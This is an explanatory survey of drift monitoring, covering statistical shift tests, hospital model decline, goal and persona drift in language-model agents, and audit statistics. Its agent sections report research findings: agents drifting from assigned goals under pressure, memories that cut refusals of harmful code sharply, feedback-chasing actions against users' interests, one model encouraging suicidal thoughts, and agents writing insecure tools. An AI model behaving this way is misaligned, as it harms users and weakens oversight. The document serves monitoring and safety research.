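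Some of the detected shifts did no harm. In a set of photographs of objects, the test detected a change in camera angle, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The test also found a difference between MNIST's own training and test images, partly because the sixes slant differently. To judge harm, Rabanser and colleagues needed correct labels, though for only 0.1% to 1% as many images as the full sample.

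More recent comparisons haven't found a detector that works in every setting. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features. When there was no drift, PSI with a threshold of 0.2 raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on none with 300 or more. When people's ages shifted by up to 20 years, KS raised an alarm on up to 90% of drift days, a classifier test on up to 46%, and MMD on almost none.

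The low false-alarm figures for KS look doubtful. At the 5% level, testing even one feature a day should give 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but Singh reports an average of 0.4 or fewer. The figures are also identical with and without a correction for multiple testing, although Singh says the correction reduced false alarms substantially.

Detecting a shift is a different task from detecting a decline in performance. *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)* (2026) evaluates methods for the second task. On one data set, the paper's new method missed 6% of performance drift events and its predecessor missed 25%, while two existing methods, STUDD and SCSD, missed nearly all of them.

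On a second data set, Electricity, the new method had the highest accuracy, 92%, but missed 280 declines. Another method, D3, missed 75, which the paper reports as 18% of the total. If both methods were tested on the same declines, there were about 417, and the new method missed about two-thirds of them. A detector can be right 92% of the time and still miss most declines when most periods contain none.

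Waiting for errors makes drift detection more reliable but slower. In *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of supply-chain forecasts, a detector based on forecast errors caught 92% of drifts but took 12 days to detect them. Statistical tests took six days and gave more false positives. Combining several detectors lowered the false-positive rate to 3.2%, or about one unnecessary retraining a month. Even when an alarm was correct, retraining didn't always restore the original accuracy. After shifts of more than 30%, it cut the forecast error from 0.217 to 0.098, still well above its original level.

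### Field evidence from hospitals

Hospital studies differ widely on how often detected drift coincides with worse performance. Kore and colleagues studied a model that identifies 14 conditions in chest X-rays, using 239,235 X-rays taken in Mississauga, Canada, between 2016 and 2020. A drift detector that combined the images with the model's outputs picked up the arrival of COVID-19 after some delay, but the model's AUROC (the AUC from earlier sections, here applied to patients with and without a condition) hardly changed. AUROC was also fairly stable under most of the shifts the researchers created by changing the mix of patients.

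This doesn't prove that the model was safe during the pandemic. A program extracted the "correct" answers from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such labels too. Overall scores also hid larger changes in the scores for individual conditions, moving by less than 3% when patients from one hospital site became more common.

The detector's sensitivity also varied between patient groups. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65. With 500 images in each sample, it never detected a rise in the share of men. With 4,000, which a small clinic might take months to collect, it needed a rise of 40%.

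*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, an earlier study, found the opposite relation between drift and harm. Its model did worse each time researchers switched to X-rays from another manufacturer, age group or department. The monitor also detected these shifts, although the result for emergency-department images was borderline (p = .05). The findings probably differ because the shifts in the tube study were larger. All of its new images came from a different source, whereas Kore and colleagues mostly changed part of the mix.

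Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts death within two weeks, using data from 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. Their detector found shifts between types of hospital and after changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests. It found none when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks. It also missed the pandemic when it compared whole periods, but detected a shift in April 2020 when it used a 14-day rolling window.

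The shifts that the detector found coincided with lower performance on at least one measure, and performance fell far more for some patient groups than for others. After the change in one of the blood tests, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The study provides much less information about performance where the detector found no shift, so it can't show how many harmful changes the detector missed.

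Subasri and colleagues also simulated updating the model after each alarm, and report that during the pandemic the updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than a frozen model's. That figure is hard to believe. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the frozen model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing, whereas the AUROCs reported for groups of diagnoses run from 0.75 to 0.87. Their finding that longer training on new data caused forgetting is more plausible. They also list feedback loops among the risks of continual learning.

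The clearest evidence of decline comes from Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, who followed four systems in routine use for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their decision thresholds in that time. Kopanitsa measured AUROC and the calibration slope b, which comes from fitting

ln(odds of the outcome) = a + b · ln(predicted odds)

A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.7 and an intercept (a) of zero, predicted risks of 5% and 80% correspond to true risks of about 11% and 73%.

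| System | AUROC before use | Months 0–5 | Later | Slope before use | Months 0–5 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C, diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D, outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

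All four systems got worse. In A and B, calibration clearly failed first, while AUROC was still close to its original value, so a monitor that tracked only AUROC would have detected the decline late. The order is less certain for C and D because their early changes are within or near the margin of error. Guan and colleagues describe a similar pattern in older research, in which seven kidney-injury models kept their ability to rank patients over nine years but lost calibration. ATC may also become unreliable under this kind of drift, since it assumes that the relation between confidence and accuracy stays the same.

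Shifts in patient demographics would have given little warning of the fall in calibration, because they had almost no association with it (standardized coefficients of −0.03 to −0.06, none distinguishable from zero). Missing inputs had a much stronger association (−0.21 to −0.42). In systems A and B, the missing items were often recent vital signs or laboratory results that hadn't arrived when the model ran. A monitor can count missing inputs immediately, whereas the correct diagnoses for system C took two to eight weeks to arrive.

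Kopanitsa's results are associations from four systems in one organization and may not hold elsewhere. The study didn't set an alarm threshold or count the declines that such an alarm would have missed. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of the US veterans' health service, identifies shifts in patient characteristics and outcome rates as two primary causes of drift. The hospital studies show that performance can decline with little movement in some common drift signals, but they don't establish how often this happens in general.

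### Adding context

Engineers often need information from outside the model to explain a drift alarm. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of this approach, called context-aware monitoring. It opens with the example of a shop whose records show a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. Three different causes could produce the same drift reading. If a campaign aimed at older customers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors, engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how young people shop, the model needs retraining. If a change in the data format has corrupted the records, engineers need to repair the pipeline.

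Bayes' rule shows why context helps:

odds of cause 1 over cause 2, given the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | cause 1) / P(evidence | cause 2)

If a pipeline fault and a real change in customers would produce the same drift reading, the reading doesn't change the odds between them. An error log can help distinguish them. Suppose engineers think a fault is a quarter as likely as a real change. If 80% of faults leave a certain error in the log, and the error appears during only 5% of real changes, finding it multiplies the odds of a fault by 16 (80% ÷ 5%), which raises the probability of a fault from 20% to 80%.

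Context can also prompt a check when no alarm sounds. With a shared calendar of policy changes, the ticket assistant's engineers would have learned about the new refund rule on Monday and could have audited some returns that afternoon. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* likewise recommends using advance knowledge of technical and clinical changes to plan adjustments.

The case for context is persuasive, but it rests more on practitioners' reports and worked examples than on measured reductions in false alarms. Somebody also has to collect the information and keep it current. Leest and colleagues report that engineers often write monitoring rules from their own judgement, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent, and record the reasons only in chat messages or personal notes. When those engineers leave, their successors may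 not know why a rule exists. Context can also mislead an engineer, who may blame a known marketing campaign for an alarm that a broken data feed caused in the same week.

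## Drift in language-model agents over long use

An agent here is a language model that works in a loop. It reads its instructions and the history so far, takes an action such as a search or a reply, and adds the result to the history. Kopanitsa's hospital models got worse although nobody had changed them. An agent with fixed weights can get worse for an additional reason, which is that it keeps adding to the text it reads before each action. "Agent drift" is a loose name for change in such a system over long use. Goal drift is movement away from the agent's assigned goal, and persona drift is movement away from its usual character.

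With fixed weights, the agent's next action depends on four things that can change:

P(action | context, memory, tools, instructions)

The context is the text of the current session, which grows at every step. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so an early mistake can become an example for later steps. When the context gets too long, many agents replace the older part with a summary, and later summarize that summary together with newer text. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten. The ticket assistant could lose a rule such as "no refunds on gift cards" this way and still answer fluently.

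| What changes | At the end of the session |
|---|---|
| Growing context | Resets |
| Summaries of earlier summaries | Reset, unless the agent saves them or starts the next session from one |
| Stored memories | Stay |
| Tools and instructions that the agent edits itself | Stay |

Engineers can find the source of a change by resetting the context and the memory separately. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 10% of the probe tickets at the end of a long session. If the errors disappear in a new session, they came from the context. If they persist in a new session but disappear once the engineers restore last month's memory, they came from the memory.

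### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Goal drift is easy to measure in a stock-trading simulation, because each purchase either serves the assigned goal or doesn't. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a fictional fund and told them, for example, to minimize the emissions of the companies in it. News articles and emails then argued for profits instead, without ever ordering the agent to change its goal. With φ for the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that suit its goal,

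goal drift = φ(no pressure) − φ(pressure)

and negative values count as zero. An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly without pressure and 60% with it has a score of 0.2.

The experiments covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds per setting. With a short goal statement, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a few sentences that instructed the agent to pursue only its assigned goal significantly reduced drift in every case.

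Another, harder test required the agent to pursue profits temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few old ones. Across the models, agents drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks, so a monitor that checks only an agent's new actions can miss much of the drift.

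Length alone doesn't seem to explain these results. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the users' messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless strings, drift rose with the number of these replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation weren't statistically significant.

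Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated it with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, using ten seeds. They also changed the score to

drift = ½ − ½ · (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total budget

If an agent has 70% of its budget in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones, its drift score is 0.3. This score depends on the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects its mistakes can return to a score of zero. Arike and colleagues' score for purchases, by contrast, accumulates over the run. Apart from minor fluctuations, the newer models showed no drift over 30 steps of pressure.

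Many models drifted when they took over from a weaker agent. Each model received the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and continued it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently, and after a longer history with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did. Several models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, much like the agents in the 2025 study.

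A company that upgrades its model midway through a long task could therefore carry the old model's drift into the new one. How often this happens probably depends on the task. In a second simulation, agents had to rank emergency patients by insurance status, under pressure to rank them by medical need. Most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. An agent that drifted towards treating the sickest patients first would score badly in this simulation, so a goal-drift score is not a measure of good conduct. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so its results may not hold for later ones.

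Menon and colleagues also looked for a quicker test. They gave each agent a user message that contradicted the system prompt and recorded which one it followed. The results predicted resistance to drift poorly. Qwen3-235B, for example, followed the system prompt more often than most but drifted readily after a takeover.

### Unsafe habits from stored experience

Agents can lose safe behaviour by learning from their own work, as Shao, Ren and colleagues found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). They had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B go through three rounds of software problems and save the strategies it drew from them. Its weights stayed fixed. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. (The other 25% of requests ended in neither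 a refusal nor a successful attack.)

The fall in refusals is very large for an agent whose memory held advice on ordinary programming. But comparing an empty memory with a full one can't show whether the strategies themselves weakened the refusals or whether any long stretch of coding advice would have done the same. Counting the memories gained and lost wouldn't have revealed the problem, which was found by running a fixed set of harmful requests before and after the memory filled.

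A second experiment examined agents that learn which actions please people. In each of 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the model received a record of past actions and the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had earned good feedback but went against the interests of the user or the company. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound.

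The researchers wrote these past experiences by hand, so the 60% figure measures the effect a misleading memory can have, not how often an agent would acquire one. They report similar results when agents formed their memories in simulated conversations. The ticket assistant could easily develop this problem. If refunds earn good ratings, it may start offering them to customers who haven't asked.

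Tools that agents make for themselves carry a similar risk. Shao and colleagues report that agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 wrote and reused tools with potential security flaws in over 76% of cases. The agents also failed to reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time, and a flawed or malicious tool would remain after the session ended.

### The Agent Stability Index

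The experiments above each measure one kind of behaviour. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a single score, the Agent Stability Index (ASI), for systems in which several agents work together. The ASI combines 12 measures in four groups.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency (C) | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; stability of written reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
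| Tool use (T) | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of use; settings |
| Coordination (I) | 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages needed to hand over a task; whether each agent keeps to its own kind of task |
| Behavioural boundaries (B) | 0.20 | Length of replies; new kinds of error; human interventions |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The score averages the three measures in each group and then combines the groups:

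ASI = 0.30·C + 0.25·T + 0.25·I + 0.20·B

The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. Rath calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

A weighted average can stay high even when one of its components falls sharply. Suppose all 12 measures start at 0.94, the typical starting value of the index in Rath's simulations.

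| What happens | C | T | I | B | ASI | Below 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | No |
| Human interventions fall to the worst score | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.88 | No |
| The whole boundaries group falls to zero | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.752 | No |
| Every measure slips to 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | Yes |

In the third row, staff are constantly correcting the agents, new errors keep appearing and replies vary wildly in length, but no alarm sounds. In the last row, moderate changes in every measure trigger an alarm, though a new product line might cause the same changes without any harm. Engineers can avoid the first problem by setting a separate limit for each measure, with the usual correction for multiple tests.

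The index also depends on choices that the paper leaves open. Several of the raw measures, such as KL divergence and the chi-squared statistic, have no upper limit, and Rath doesn't give the formula that converts them to a scale from 0 to 1. It is unclear how far the windows overlap. If they don't overlap, three of them take 150 interactions. The median workflow in the study has only 127, so more than half of the workflows could then never set off the alarm.

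All 847 workflows in the study were simulated, and so were the losses in performance. Task success was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones, and human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, although parts of the paper discuss them as if they were measurements of real agents. The comparison is also partly circular, because human interventions are one of the 12 measures used to decide which systems count as drifting.

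Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Rath reports that the index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first 100 and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400, which adds up to a drop of 0.54 in those two stretches alone. But the fastest-falling group reportedly lost only 46% over 500 interactions, and a weighted average can't fall by a larger share than its fastest-falling part. The list of measures is a useful guide to what engineers might log, but the weights and the 0.75 threshold still need testing on real systems.

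### Distance from the original task

A simpler measure compares what an agent is working on now with what someone asked it to do. It relies on text embeddings, in which similar meanings usually get similar lists of numbers. With x₀ for the embedding of the original task and xₜ for the agent's state at step t,

task drift = 1 − cos(xₜ, x₀)

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If x₀ is (1, 0) and xₜ is (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and the drift is 0.2.

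The embedding distance between an agent's original task and its current work is easy to compute but hard to interpret. An agent asked to find out why refunds are rising may end up studying warehouse delays, which is far from the original wording but may be the right thing to do. Conversely, "approve refunds after 30 days" and "never approve refunds after 30 days" may have very similar embeddings even though they are opposite instructions.

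Barak Or (2026), in *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems*, adds a measure based on prediction errors. The idea comes from the Kalman filter, a method for tracking moving objects such as aircraft, which compares each new measurement with a prediction. In this case, the prediction is the agent's current state x̂ₜ and the measurement is the embedding yₜ of the passage that its search tool returns:

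νₜ = 1 − cos(x̂ₜ, yₜ)

Dₜ = average of ν²/S over the last three steps

S is the typical size of ν² in normal operation. The alarm sounds when Dₜ exceeds the 95th percentile of its normal values.

The test used 120 runs of 30 steps. Each run was based on a question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several passages. From step 5 on, the search tool returned real passages for a different question. The alarm went off in 79% of the runs, on average 7.8 steps after the fault began. A recovery procedure, which could switch tools, limit updates or return to an earlier state, restored normal readings in only 3% of the detected cases.

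Prediction errors can return to normal because the agent has adopted the wrong subject. Suppose its state starts at (1, 0), every wrong passage has the embedding (0, 1), and the state moves 35% of the way towards each passage it reads.

| Wrong passages read | Error on the next passage | Task drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.87 |

By the fifth passage, the agent predicts the wrong material almost perfectly. The paper's agent without a recovery procedure showed the same pattern. Engineers who use prediction errors should therefore also track how far the agent has drifted from its original task.

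The paper reports a detection rate of 79% for the agent with recovery but only 7% for the agent without it. According to the published algorithm, however, the recovery procedure does nothing until the alarm sounds, so both agents should set off the alarm about equally often. The paper also claims that detection comes before task failure, but it reports no figures on task failure and no false-alarm rate for undisturbed runs.

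### A failed test of early warning

Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, looked for a signal that would change before people noticed anything wrong. The study tested Ada, an agent built on Claude Sonnet with a 4,200-token description of its character. Tanner asked Ada three fixed questions 50 times each: a challenge to its identity, a request for a status update, and a question about what persists between sessions. The distance d between two questions is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the first ten tokens of Ada's replies to each.

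A quantity from geometry called magnitude turns these distances into one number, which is roughly the effective number of distinct points. For n points at equal distances d,

magnitude = n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−d))

With a short context, openings to different questions never matched, so all three distances were at their maximum of √(ln 2), or 0.833, and magnitude was 1.604. After about 143,000 tokens of filler text, magnitude had fallen to 1.588 (95% interval 1.578 to 1.602). In a similar test, Ada stopped opening two of its replies with "I". Tanner still rated the replies 5 out of 5 for quality, and initially took this as a sign that the geometric signal came first.

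The cause turned out to be the filler text, which repeated the same bureaucratic passage. When Tanner used varied text instead, the distances stayed at their maximum, to eight decimal places, up to 150,000 tokens. In the revised paper, Tanner therefore withdraws the claim that a long context alone caused the change.

Even without this problem, the experiment couldn't have established early warning, because Ada's rated quality never fell and there was no failure to predict. The statistical result was also weaker than it looks. The distances started at their maximum, so magnitude could not rise, and any overlap between the openings would lower it.

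In a preliminary test, Tanner found that ten turns of flattering pressure changed Ada's replies and that restating the character description once didn't reverse the change. Tanner also cites Ding and others, who found in a 2026 benchmark of 23 models that summarizing a session didn't reliably undo persona drift but a single reminder restored the trained manner. The two results on reminders don't obviously agree, and Tanner's test didn't control for the effect of adding a message, whatever its content.

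### Reading character from activations

Engineers who have access to a model's activations can look for persona drift there. A persona vector is the difference between two averages:

v = average activation with a trait − average activation without it

A vector in a model's activation space can represent a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. Projecting new activations onto this vector shows how strongly the trait is present. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), engineers can extract such a vector automatically from a plain-language description of the trait and use it for monitoring without retraining the model.

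*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) extends work by Chen, Arditi and others (2025), who used persona vectors to detect changes in behaviour after fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models play 275 characters, from analysts to ghosts, and subtracted the average activation for these roles from the average for the default assistant. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A low value along it means that the model is far from its usual persona.

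They then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other language models as the users. The models stayed near the assistant persona when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation, as the reading fell, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

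Despite its name, this drift may not accumulate. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. A few practical questions could bring the model back. Much of the movement is therefore a response to changed inputs rather than a lasting change in state, although earlier turns influence what the user says next.

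To test whether low readings are associated with harm, Lu and colleagues started 2,750 conversations in different roles and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between the reading and the rate of harmful answers had a magnitude between 0.39 and 0.52, so the reading accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Conversations with readings near the assistant end very rarely produced harmful answers, so the axis is better for confirming that a model is unlikely to cause harm than for identifying when it will.

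The same reading can also trigger a correction. With h for the activation, v for the axis scaled to length 1, and τ for the lowest acceptable reading, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

The intervention raises any reading below the threshold τ to τ and leaves other readings unchanged. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. All three models in the study are open-weight and lack active reasoning modes, and the authors acknowledge that none is at the frontier.

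### What each measure needs

Users of a hosted model usually have only text and records of actions. The table shows what each measure requires and how far researchers have compared it with actual failures.

| Measure | What it needs | Check against failure |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-drift score | Record of actions, and a task with a known right choice | Measures failure to follow the goal directly, in simulated tasks |
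| Refusal rate | Text, and a fixed set of harmful requests | Measures unsafe behaviour directly |
| Agent Stability Index | Text, tool logs and records of human interventions | Only in a simulation of the agents themselves |
| Distance from the task | Text and an embedding model | No task-failure figures |
| Prediction error | Text, search results and an embedding model | No task-failure figures |
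| Magnitude | Text from many repeated questions | None possible, because rated quality never fell |
| Assistant Axis | Internal activations | Correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with harmful answers |

The direct tests have the best support, but they need repeated runs and cover only the situations that engineers thought to include. A probe sent in a live session also becomes part of the context and can change the agent's later behaviour. Engineers can avoid this by copying the session, with its memory and tools, and testing the copy.

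## Testing whether behaviour stays within stated bounds

Refusal rates and goal-drift scores measure behaviour directly, but a company still has to decide how much bad behaviour it will accept. The bound can come from company policy, a contract or a legal duty. For the ticket assistant, the bound is that at most 2% of tickets get a wrong refund decision. The assistant's behaviour can change without exceeding this bound, and it may already exceed the bound even if it hasn't changed.

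| | Within the 2% bound | Outside the 2% bound |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has moved | Fine-tuning changes 6% of its decisions, and its error rate falls from 1.5% to 1.2% | Fine-tuning teaches it to refund anyone who complains twice, and its error rate rises from 1.5% to 5% |
| The assistant hasn't moved | Its decisions and its error rate of 1.5% stay the same | Its error rate was 3% at launch and still is |

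Drift metrics compare the assistant with its own past, so they can't detect an error rate that has been 3% since launch.

### Equivalence tests

A drift test that raises no alarm doesn't show that a system is stable. Suppose auditors find 3 errors in 200 refund decisions in March and 5 in 200 in April. The rise in the error rate from 1.5% to 2.5% is far from statistically significant (p = 0.47). But the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from −1.3 to +3.3 percentage points, so the system may have improved slightly or become much worse. Interpreting such results as "no difference" is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science, according to *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026).

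An ordinary significance test assumes no change until the data show otherwise, so a team that collects very little data will nearly always pass. An equivalence test assumes the system has changed by at least some margin Δ, so the team has to collect enough data to reject that assumption. *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) describes this as moving the burden of proof.

The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for psychologists. With d for the observed change and s for its standard error, a team can claim equivalence at the 5% level if

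(d + Δ)/s > 1.645 and (Δ − d)/s > 1.645

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −Δ and Δ. Suppose the auditors check 5,000 decisions a month instead, find error rates of 1.5% and 1.7%, and set Δ at one percentage point. The standard error is 0.25 points and the two ratios are 4.8 and 3.2, so the auditors can rule out a change of one point or more in either direction. If only an increase in errors matters, the ratio with Δ − d is enough, and statisticians call the result non-inferiority.

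Significance tests can flag trivial differences when samples are very large. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) raises this problem for pricing models. With an equivalence test, if the true gap between groups of customers is within the tolerance, a pricing model is more likely to pass as the sample grows.

The team has to choose Δ before seeing the data. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends tying it to something substantive, such as a service agreement, rather than picking a round number. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of five percentage points to test whether eight models perform alike, because the gap between these models and another group was 30 to 48 points. Five points is small by comparison, but users might still care about a difference of that size.

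*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates, after the fact, the smallest margin that each result would satisfy. It calls these margins exclusion bounds and doesn't treat them as evidence of equivalence. In one replication, the estimated effect was −0.08 standard deviations, but the data couldn't rule out an effect as large as 0.43, so the paper treats the result as inconclusive. It also warns that changes below the bound can accumulate, so a team that tests every week also needs a fixed reference to compare against.

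TOST compares a single number, such as an error rate. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) extends the idea to whole distributions by testing whether the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is below a margin. This could support a claim that incoming tickets have barely changed. But MMD depends on the kernel, so engineers may find it hard to justify their choice of margin.

Showing that the error rate is equivalent to last month's doesn't establish compliance either. If last month's rate was 3% and that exceeded the bound, a successful equivalence test shows that the assistant is probably still exceeding it.

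### An error limit from drift readings

Engineers may want to calculate a limit on the error rate from drift and churn. An inequality connects drift to the error rate, which is the average 0–1 loss, where a wrong decision counts as 1 and a right one as 0.

Let f₀ and f₁ be the old and new versions of the assistant. Let P₀ and P₁ be the old and current joint distributions of tickets and correct decisions. If the new version gets a ticket wrong, either the old version would have got it wrong too or the two versions disagree. So

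P₁(f₁ wrong) ≤ P₁(f₀ wrong) + P₁(f₁ and f₀ disagree)

The last term is churn on current tickets. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. One such event is that the old version makes an error, which gives

P₁(f₀ wrong) ≤ P₀(f₀ wrong) + TV(P₀, P₁)

Together,

current error ≤ old error + TV(P₀, P₁) + churn

Suppose the old error rate was 0.5% and churn is 0.8%. Returns have risen from 20% to 30% of tickets and deliveries have fallen by the same amount, a total variation of 10%. Sorting tickets into categories can hide differences but can't create them, so the total variation between the full distributions is at least 10%. The upper limit on the current error rate is therefore at least 0.5% + 10% + 0.8%, or 11.3%, which is too high to confirm that the rate is within the 2% bound.

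The assistant may still be well within its stated bound. If the old version gets 0.4% of delivery and billing tickets and 0.9% of returns tickets wrong in both periods, the new mix raises its error rate only from 0.50% to 0.55%. Churn can add at most 0.8 points, for a maximum total of 1.35%. The inequality gives a much higher figure because it allows for the old version getting all the additional returns tickets wrong.

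Engineers also can't measure TV(P₀, P₁) without knowing the correct decisions, because it depends on them as well as on the tickets. When the company in the earlier example banned refunds on returns, the tickets stayed the same, but the correct decision changed for 20% of them. The total variation was therefore zero for the tickets alone and 20% for tickets and correct decisions together. With no old errors and no churn, the inequality limits the new error rate to 20%. The actual rate equalled that limit, so nobody can tighten the inequality in general without further assumptions.

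Collecting correct answers in order to estimate the joint variation would make little sense, since auditors with those answers could simply count the errors.

### Random audits

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a bound b with 95% confidence, auditors need enough decisions to make an error-free sample unlikely at that rate:

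(1 − b)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

At a 2% error rate, the probability of 149 decisions without an error is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 0.049, so 149 error-free decisions are enough to support a 2% bound at 95% confidence. A 0.1% bound requires 2,995. Under the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, if an event doesn't occur in n cases, the 95% interval for its rate runs from 0 to approximately 3/n.

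Auditors can allow for some errors by planning a larger sample.

| Errors allowed | Decisions needed for a 2% bound | Decisions needed for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 236 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 313 | 6,294 |

They have to choose a row before they start. If they plan 149 checks but extend to 236 after finding one error, an assistant with an error rate of exactly 2% has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

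A system can easily fail the audit while satisfying its bound, so a failed audit does not prove a violation. If the assistant's true error rate is 1.2%, it has only a 17% chance of completing 149 checks without an error. For it to have an 80% chance of passing, the audit would need about 1,600 checks and would have to allow more errors.

The result covers only the versions and the period from which the auditors sampled. If the assistant gets an update on Wednesday and the auditors sample the whole week, they have tested the average error rate of two versions, and one of them may be over the limit. The next week's tickets will be different, and the refund policy may be too. The overall error rate can also be low when the rate for one kind of ticket is high. If returns are 20% of tickets and account for all the errors, a 2% overall error rate means a 10% error rate on returns. To support the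 bound for returns alone, auditors need to sample 149 returns.

Churn can extend an audit of an old version to a new one on the same tickets, because the total variation between the two sets of inputs is then zero. If 299 error-free checks support a limit of 1% on the old version's error rate, and the new version disagrees with the old one on 0.8% of those tickets, the new version's error rate on them is at most 1.8%, plus a margin for error in the churn estimate. The limit doesn't extend to next month's tickets.

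### Tracking the error rate continuously

An audit of fixed size gives one verdict, but auditors who check a few decisions every day need limits that stay valid however often they look. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) provides such limits using a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that contain the true value at every step with a stated overall probability.

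The method estimates an upper limit U on the model's original error rate from labelled cases. As correct answers arrive for new cases, it updates a lower limit Lₜ on the average error rate since deployment. The alarm sounds when

Lₜ > U + ε

where ε is the increase that the company will tolerate. For an absolute bound, the right-hand side is simply that bound, so the ticket assistant's alarm would sound when Lₜ exceeds 2%.

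If the average error rate stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, which the user chooses. This guarantee requires a loss with a maximum, such as an error rate, and independent cases. The distribution can otherwise change in any way. The correct answers can arrive late, but this delays the alarm.

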